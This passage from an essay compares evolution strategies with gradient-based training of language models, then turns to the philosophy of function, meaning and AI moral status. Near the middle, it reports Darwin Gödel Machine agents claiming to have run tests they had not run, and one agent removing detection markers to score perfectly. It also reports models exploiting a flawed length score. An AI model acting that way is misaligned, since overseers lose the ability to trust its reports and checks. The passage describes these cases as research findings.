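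Those networks were thousands of times smaller than today's language models, and few people expected the method to scale. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, adjusting all the weights and using only 30 candidates per round. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same question.

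Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases. The two teams' Countdown results for the same models show where they differ most:

| Model and method | Accuracy reported by Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy reported by Abdi and colleagues |
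|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well in both studies, while GRPO's score more than doubled from the first to the second. Weak reinforcement learning runs may therefore explain much of the early lead for evolution strategies, even though Qiu's team tuned their settings separately for each model.

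*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with an evolution strategy given the same amount of computation. In its results, the better method depends on how many answers a model may give. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics and tested it on six tasks. With one answer per question, its average score rose from 44.1 to 47.1 per cent under GRPO and to 45.9 under the evolution strategy. When the model gave 32 answers and needed only one to be correct, the score fell from 78.6 to 77.0 under GRPO but rose to 80.4 under the evolution strategy. GRPO had made the model's answers less varied, much as strong natural selection reduces the variation in a population. On a model with 7 billion weights, however, the evolution strategy slightly lowered the average score with one answer.

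The studies also disagree about side effects. Abdi's team found that a model trained on Countdown with an evolution strategy gradually lost about 10 per cent on an unrelated language test, while the GRPO model's score stayed steady. Ba's team confirmed that evolution strategies move the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO but found no general loss of other abilities. They could undo most of the smaller weight changes without much harm to the trained skill. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi's model had only 200 training examples. That explanation is plausible, but Ba's team did not test it by repeating the Countdown run with more data.

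Sarkar's team made large populations practical. Changing every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 layer separately at random takes 16.8 million numbers for each candidate. The team multiplies two random lists of 4,096 numbers to produce a change for every weight, so each candidate needs only 8,192 numbers. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this shortcut adds less than 0.1 per cent to the squared error for a layer of that size. Sarkar's team used it to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights, for which GRPO needed too much memory, and raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent.

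The same team used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train its whole-number language model from scratch. The model predicted text better than a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation, scoring 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better). But training it took about 180 times as much computing time, and the other network used only a basic form of gradient descent. There is little reason to replace backpropagation in pretraining, where the right next word is known and the score has a gradient.

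It is unclear how the comparison changes as models grow. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) trained robot-control models to act in a different style. For the same total change in the weights, making ten times as many weights trainable strengthened the change in style about 3.3-fold with GRPO but only 1.7-fold with an evolution strategy. Yet Ba's team found that larger language models needed fewer candidates per round. Both results could hold if pretraining leaves a large model with many directions in which a small change helps, so a random search easily finds some.

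### Improvement when every candidate is worse

It is puzzling that 30 candidates can improve a model with billions of weights when they estimate the gradient so poorly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports the even stranger finding that, in long stretches of training, all 30 candidates scored below their parent, yet the parent still improved from round to round.

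Suppose the parent scores 0.80 and three candidates score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The program subtracts the candidates' average from each candidate's score and divides by their spread, which gives them weights of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The next parent moves away from the worst candidate and towards the best, although both scored below the current parent.

This works because, with billions of weights, random changes of a given strength all move a candidate almost equally far. All the candidates therefore lose about the same amount by moving away from a good position, and the differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Averaging the candidates cancels much of the movement in unhelpful directions, and the new parent moves less than a tenth as far as the candidates did, according to Dailey's formula. Training was slower when the team used changes small enough for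 some candidates to beat the parent. Following only the best candidate's direction also worked less well than averaging all 30.

The earliest evolution strategy, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. In Dailey's runs, that rule would have left the parent unchanged for most of the training. Modern evolution strategies update the weights in proportion to the covariance between the candidates' scores and their weights. This covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, so the update counts as selection in the broad sense, but no candidate becomes a parent or leaves a copy. Despite their name, these methods resemble training one network more than breeding many.

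### Evolved starting weights and merged models

Selection and training can also do different jobs. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, bred networks for their ability to learn. In each generation, they trained every network by gradient descent and then scored it. The best networks' offspring inherited the weights their parents had *before* training, with small random changes. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning affected which networks reproduced, but offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

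In one task, networks learned to associate plants and animals with their attributes. Networks with no evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required standard, but after 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed 148. Unevolved networks also learned to separate plants from animals before they separated birds from fish, while evolved networks came to distinguish all levels of category at about the same time.

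Saving about 1,450 passes for one learner required training and testing a whole population in each of those 4,000 generations. That much computation makes sense if very many learners will start from the same weights, as animals of one species start from similar genomes. Midler and Pan Vazquez also evolved and tested their networks on the same small tasks, so it is still unknown whether evolved starting weights would speed up learning in general.

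In evolutionary model merging, training comes before selection. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI took a language model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics, all trained by gradient descent. They then used an evolution strategy to search for the proportions in which to combine the models' weights, layer by layer. Evolution suits this search because there are far fewer proportions to set than weights, and it doesn't need the gradient of the score. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the three original models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0 per cent, though nearly all of its knowledge still came from training.

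### Language models as a source of variation

Random changes work badly on computer programs, since altering one character usually breaks them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model write the changes instead. The system keeps a store of programs, shows the model some of the better ones with their scores, and asks for an improvement. Automatic tests then score the new program, which may enter the store and serve as a parent later. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. It also found a job-scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

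The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to its self-rewriting agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In 80 rounds, the best agent's score on one set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so all the improvement came from the code. The system also keeps weaker agents in its archive, and some of them were ancestors of the best ones.

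Later systems choose parents more carefully. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's promise from the scores of all its descendants, because its designers found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to its descendants' performance. That resembles Doolittle's proposal to apply selection to whole clades. ShinkaEvolve, also from Sakana AI, found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only about 150 programs.

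The variation in these systems is informed, because a language model trained on a great deal of code is given the scores of earlier attempts and suggests changes that seem likely to help. These changes are not "blind" in Campbell's sense, so selection contributes less than it does for antibodies. Selection still matters because the model often can't predict which changes will work. In its developers' tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when it had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. It also did worse with a weaker language model.

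### Searching for novelty

Selecting for closeness to a goal can lead a search into a dead end, as Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed by evolving simulated robots in a maze. In one version, they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the other, they selected robots that finished somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was. They measured novelty as the average distance from a robot's final position to the nearest positions that other robots had reached. If the three nearest were 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot's novelty score was 2.

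In the harder maze, selecting robots for closeness to the exit led to one reaching it in 3 of 40 runs, because robots kept getting stuck in dead ends near it. Selecting for novelty succeeded in 39, because once every dead end was familiar, only robots that went further could score well. But when Lehman and Stanley opened up the outside of the maze, novelty search rarely succeeded, because robots could find endless new places to stop that had nothing to do with the exit.

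Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution in nature combines both kinds of search. Organisms improve at what they do, but they also escape competition by finding new ways to live, and they need only be good enough to survive and reproduce. "Quality-diversity" algorithms imitate this by keeping the best solution of each type, so that a slow robot with an unusual gait doesn't have to compete with a fast one that walks normally. AlphaEvolve's archive of programs borrows from these methods. In all of them, a person decides which differences count as new, because a search that rewarded any difference would fill its archive with random noise.

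### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers might be able to produce it without understanding it, by simulating evolution on a large enough computer. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in 2012 and estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, mostly in insects. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second, so simulating them all in real time would take about 10²⁸ per second. Compressing a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies this by a billion, to 10³⁷. The most detailed neuron models would raise that to about 10⁴⁴.

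Even the smaller figure comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ calculations over the year, more than 10²¹ times as many as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-0.6B. That figure also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings.

Engineers would not have to be as wasteful as nature. Most of those insects were never under selection for abstract thought, whereas a designer could test for it directly and shorten the generations. Nobody knows how much this would save. Our own existence also doesn't show that evolution is likely to produce intelligence, because even if it did so on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to ask about it would live on such a planet. A faithful simulation of Earth's history might therefore repeatedly fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite evidence that some of the steps are not so rare: animals such as octopuses and crows became fairly intelligent independently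 of our own ancestors. That evidence does not cover the last steps to human intelligence, which happened only once.

The calculation gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed for one route to artificial minds. Language models were built by a different route that needs far less computation, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

### What designers can specify and inspect

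With neuroevolution, a designer chooses the score, the encoding and the kinds of mutation. With gradient descent, a designer can also supply the right answer for each example, which gives more detailed control over what the network learns. Either way, the resulting weights are hard to interpret. When a language model proposes changes to programs, people can read each version and compare it with its parent.

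All these methods can produce a high score without the result the designer wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and some evolved into tall towers that moved fast by falling over. Baxter's early networks earned perfect scores but could learn only if the examples came in the same order as during their evolution. He fixed this by testing each network under five randomly chosen conditions in every generation.

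Gradient training can also exploit flaws in how answers are scored. Qiu's team trained a model to give short answers by scoring only how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. If the correct answer was "Red", any three characters earned full marks. Models trained with GRPO, a gradient method, sometimes produced meaningless symbols unless the team added a penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy did not exploit the score even without the penalty, in four runs at each of its two reported settings. Qiu's team suggests that small changes to a model usually break an exploit, so a method that scores many similar models together tends to avoid them. The result comes from one task and one model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

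Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reported running tests that they had not run. The developers added a check that looked for special markers in the agents' records, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The developers could find out how because the archive contained the exact change to the code.

Evolved starting weights leave no such trace. On a simpler version of the cart problem, with one pole, Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than a network with random weights. But its pushes matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict. On the task with plants and animals, evolved networks also looked unskilled before training but then learned ten times faster than usual. Testing only the networks' performance before training would have missed what selection had built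 into them.

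## Whether a history of selection or training gives mental states purposes and interests

The purpose of the violinist's heart is to pump blood. It is less clear whether the circuits she acquired through practice have purposes too. Many philosophers hold that a body part gets its purpose from a history of selection, so for them the answer depends on which processes count as selection. Some also hold that a thought's purpose determines what it is about. On their view, what counts as selection also affects whether the internal states of a trained network can refer to anything.

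### Functions as selected effects

According to the leading theory, zebras have stripes because tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. Stripes also make zebras easy for people to recognise, but nobody thinks that is what stripes are for. The selected-effects theory, which the philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed independently in the 1980s, explains the difference by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it. If striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred flies, then deterring flies is the stripes' function.

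In a 2024 article, Garson defends the theory on the grounds that it lets a trait's function help explain why the trait exists, and that it accounts for malfunction. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what it can do now.

The theory requires selection because an effect can help a thing persist without being its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Critics replied with the case of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out any scientist who tries to mend the hose, so the leak persists because of this effect, but knocking out scientists is not its function.

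Millikan also requires copying. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, explains Millikan's idea of a copy with a photocopier. If the marks on the original page had been different, the marks on the copy would have been too. The violinist's left arm is not a copy of her mother's in this sense, since she would have been born with two arms even if her mother had lost one in childhood. Her genes are copies, though, and her arms and heart get their functions from the genes that build them.

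Reading is a problem for anyone who accepts only genetic evolution as a source of functions. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until recently. Yet literate adults have a patch of cortex, the visual word form area, that in English readers responds especially to strings of letters that follow English spelling rules. Neuroscientists say its function is to help people recognise words. A stroke that damages it can leave someone unable to read normally, which counts as a malfunction only if the area has a function.

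Millikan answers that a new trait can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. When a chameleon matches a background that no chameleon has met before, its new pattern has no history of selection, but the mechanism that rearranges its skin pigment does. That mechanism works by producing patterns that conceal the animal, so the new pattern has the *derived* function of concealment. The visual word form area could likewise derive its function from whatever evolved mechanism produced it. Garson objects that nobody can tell which mechanism that is. It might be one for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking regularities of any kind. His objection shows that derived functions can be hard to identify, but they may still exist.

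### Functions without reproduction

Garson's own solution is to drop the requirement of copying. On his generalised theory, an activity is a trait's function if it helped the trait to leave more copies than its rivals in a population, or just to last longer than they did. Garson calls the second case differential *retention*. Roloff retells one of his examples, which comes from J. Z. Young's work on octopuses:

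1. An octopus has a neuron that fires when it sees a crab. One synapse connects this neuron to a cell that triggers attack, and another connects it to a cell that triggers retreat.
2. The two synapses start out equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat.
3. A crab appears, the octopus attacks, and the crab hurts it.
4. The pain inhibits the attack synapse, so the octopus will probably retreat from the next crab.

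The retreat synapse lasted because it makes the octopus retreat from crabs, so causing that retreat is now its function, even though neither it nor its rival has reproduced. If a child's connections for recognising words outlast their rivals because they help the child read, they acquire a function in the same way.

This gives functions to fewer learned connections than one might expect. Garson excludes synapses that merely grow stronger through use, without affecting the survival of others, because otherwise nearly every busy synapse would have a function, for much the same reason as the leaking hose. Activity seems to build many connections directly instead of selecting them from a surplus. Connections built this way in the violinist's brain would have no function on Garson's theory unless they derived one as the chameleon's pattern does.

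Roloff thinks functions that come from retention are at best a marginal case, because they explain less. The octopus's experience explains why one synapse is still there, while selection among genes explains why new hearts keep appearing in animals born after the selection took place. This difference counts against Garson only if a function has to explain the existence of new things as well as the survival of old ones.

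### Rocks on a beach

A more common objection is that Garson's theory assigns functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because their hardness slows erosion by the waves. If differential retention is enough to give a trait a function, the hardness has the function of resisting erosion, and a hard rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

Garson first replied that rocks on a beach are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the surf. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas the members of a population interact widely. In response, Peter Schulte described rocks crashing down a mountain, and Brandon Conley described rocks in a rock tumbler, where every rock can hit every other.

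In the 2024 article, Garson concedes that he needs a better definition of a population. He now requires its members to affect one another through their use of a common resource, whether they compete for it or help each other reach it. If two hungry mice run for the same food pellet and the faster one gets it, she harms the other by using up something they both need. If she fell off a ledge and landed on him, she would harm him without competing for anything. Rocks in a tumbler also damage each other without using a common resource, so they don't count as a population.

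The new definition excludes the rocks, and it fits the kitten's visual system if fibres from the two eyes compete for a chemical that supports growth. It fits the octopus less well, because pain weakens the attack synapse directly and the two synapses need not draw on a shared supply. Garson would have to add a shared supply to the example or stop using it.

Going back to requiring copying would not remove all the odd cases, however. Garson cites an imaginary machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they are copied more and eventually predominate. Smoothness has spread through differential reproduction, but few people would say it has a function.

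### What a mental state is about

When a fly passes a frog, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue shoots out. The cells also fire at a small pellet. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explains meaning by function, can count this as an error. Ancestral frogs survived because such cells helped them catch flies, so the cells have the function of detecting flies, and they misrepresent the pellet. If the cells instead meant whatever makes them fire, they would mean "fly or pellet" and could never misrepresent anything.

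The main defenders of this approach applied it to learning as well as genetic evolution. Millikan counted operant learning as selection, because acts recur. On her view, a violinist's way of bowing can have a function directly, even though the violinist's synapses cannot. Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that learning gives internal states functions of their own. If a rat learns that a tone means food, a state that indicates the tone comes to control the rat's movements *because* it indicates the tone, and so acquires the function of indicating it. David Papineau similarly held that learning selects beliefs for their effects.

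These extensions matter because people think about many things their ancestors never encountered, such as the flatbed scanner in one of Garson's examples. If genetic evolution were the only source of meaning, the thought of a scanner would have to be a compound of simpler thoughts with evolved meanings. If learning can also supply meanings, the thought of a scanner may be a new simple thought.

Any theory based on history has trouble with Swampman, whom Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living man. Swampman talks and acts like the original, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped him, so on such a theory his thoughts are about nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion, that Swampman would have no settled meanings at first. The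 paper also argues that a theory based only on evolutionary history will struggle with artificial systems. Language models are in a better position than Swampman, though, because training has shaped them.

### Reference in language models

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a model trained only on text cannot grasp what the text is about. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It can reply sensibly about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and cannot connect the word with the thing.

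Some researchers point out that a model's internal states can mirror the world. For example, the states that colour words produce are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams replies that such matches are easy to find and prove little on their own. A match gives a state real-world content only if the system exploits the match, so that the system's success at some task depends on how good the match is. He thinks text-only models might meet this condition, but it is hard to say what task involving the world a system performs if it only receives and produces text.

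Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state can refer to something only if it carries information about that thing and has the right kind of history. Text carries information about the world because it was written by people who live in the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model adds one more link to that chain of communication.

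The required history is harder to find in language models. A model can predict the next word correctly even if the sentence is false. But developers then usually train models further on human ratings, and raters are often instructed to prefer true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement is the model's own error, judged against how the world is. On their account, visual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things in the world. An early model called CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, but they conclude that it fails to refer, because it was trained only to match them correctly.

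The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* allowed that learning might be enough without selection. The final version (2026) makes a history of selection one of its two conditions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the paper's argument that models meet this condition because training is itself a form of selection through learning.

That claim is doubtful for gradient descent, which does not select between variants. On Garson's theory, a model's weights would also have to affect one another through a common resource, and in a sense they do. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 2 by one weight and an input of 1 by another, then adds the results, and the total should be 1. Trained alone from zero, the second weight would rise to 1. Trained together from zero in small steps, the weights settle at 0.4 and 0.2, because the first removes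 most of the error that would have raised the second. The remaining error is a little like a limited supply of food. But both weights stay in the network, so it is a stretch to say that one has outlasted the other.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would do better to keep their earlier position. Their argument requires a learning process whose standard of success depends on the world, but that process does not also have to count as selection, let alone evolution. Dretske's rat example shows how such a process could give a state a function.

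Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that people, rather than the world, set the standard for a language model. A frog that snapped at shadows went hungry, whereas a language model's training depends on whether people approve of its text. In Cojocariu's view, the model's connection to the world derives from its raters. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also traces any reference in language models back to people, whose habits of referring to things leave patterns in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

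Cojocariu's objection is strong where raters are wrong. If most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour saying so, and the model's states may have the function of tracking what raters believe instead of what is true. The objection is weaker when raters are not involved. Developers also train a model on whether a program it wrote passes its tests, and no rater's opinion can change the result. Some recent robots are much closer to the frog. In a summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that these robots learn from combinations of images, language and movement, and that training preserves some of their internal states because these help the robot to act successfully.

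They also suggest that a model's states might refer to things for which people have no concepts, because its training rewards different distinctions from those that matter to people. Such a state could have a definite meaning even if English has no word for it.

### Whether feeling depends on history

None of this shows that a model feels anything. The violinist's heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't feel anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious.

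Dretske argued in 1995 that the felt quality of a sense experience depends on what evolution gave the senses the function of indicating. He accepted that Swampman would therefore have no experiences, even while screaming from a burned hand. On this view, it matters a great deal whether a system has the right kind of history. But the view also implies that two beings could be identical atom for atom while one is in agony and the other feels nothing, which is a serious drawback.

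The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a different reason to doubt that computers could be conscious. In a 2025 article, he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things like heartbeat and temperature, and emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. Even individual cells must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, and a computer has no equivalent. A simulation of a living body might therefore not be conscious, just as a simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

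Seth's argument about feeling concerns what living things do and what they are made of, not where they came from, though people sometimes describe it as saying that only evolved creatures can feel. If chemists assembled a cell that fed and repaired itself, it would be alive without having evolved. In a related argument about agency, Hamidi and Deacon contrast standard reinforcement learning, where an engineer supplies the reward, with animals, whose rewards come from their need to keep their bodies within survivable limits. Evolution set those limits, but Hamidi and Deacon argue that it cannot by itself explain what makes something an agent, because evolution can begin only once there are things that replicate.

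Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues also look at present organisation, but they don't require life. In their 2023 report, they assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. They drew up a list of 14 indicators from several scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, a state becomes conscious when it is made available to all of a system's many specialised parts at once, so the list includes a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems they examined, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. A network that engineers had bred and one that they had trained would get the same assessment if they were organised in the same way.

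Seth and Butlin's group disagree about whether computation is enough for consciousness, but neither position depends on whether learning counts as evolution. No experiment has settled the disagreement, because both sides rely on theories based on studies of humans and other animals.

History still matters as evidence of consciousness. If an injured crab tends its wound and gives up food to avoid being hurt again, its behaviour is some reason to think it feels pain, because it has not learned to do this by imitating people. A language model has learned from many human descriptions of pain and could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have called this the gaming problem. We can use a model's training to judge how strong its words are as evidence, even if training has no bearing on whether a system with its organisation is conscious.

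### Whose interests count

A being has interests in the moral sense only if things can go well or badly for it in a way that others ought to take into account for its own sake. Having parts with functions does not guarantee this. John Basl has argued that if selection gave plants interests merely by giving their parts functions, many artefacts would have interests too, since people select artefacts for their effects. He thinks it more sensible to conclude that such interests, if they exist, carry no moral weight.

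A function can even work against the person who has it. Harriet Fagerberg points out that, on Garson's theory, the brain's reward system might have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. Garson accepts that functions can conflict in this way. If the violinist became addicted, the circuits that drove her to the drug would be performing their learned function properly even though her life was going badly.

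The same applies to artificial systems. If training favoured a model's tendency to avoid being switched off, that tendency might have a function and might make the model dangerous, but it would not follow that switching the model off harms it. Conversely, if a model suffered as a by-product of its training, the suffering would have no function but would still be bad for the model.

Most philosophers agree that a being that can suffer has interests, but they disagree about whether a being that feels nothing could have them. In 2024 Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, described consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing. Robust agency might include setting goals, making plans and reflecting on them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some existing AI agents may have wellbeing even if they are not conscious,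 because they have desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Others reply that nothing can matter to a being that has no experiences.

If Swampman were conscious and burned his hand, it would be cruel to withhold treatment on the grounds that his nerves had no evolutionary history. Anyone who agrees can still hold that his pain has no biological function. They can also doubt that an artificial mind suffers, but if it does, they cannot consistently dismiss its suffering just because training or engineering produced it.

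With AI systems, it can also be unclear who or what would have the interests. The violinist has one body and one continuous life, but the same model weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and a developer may connect them to a saved memory, a planning program and other models. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has states with meaning, and the same question applies to interests. If ending a conversation harmed anyone, it might harm the model, the temporary character in that conversation or the whole system, and these could have different interests.
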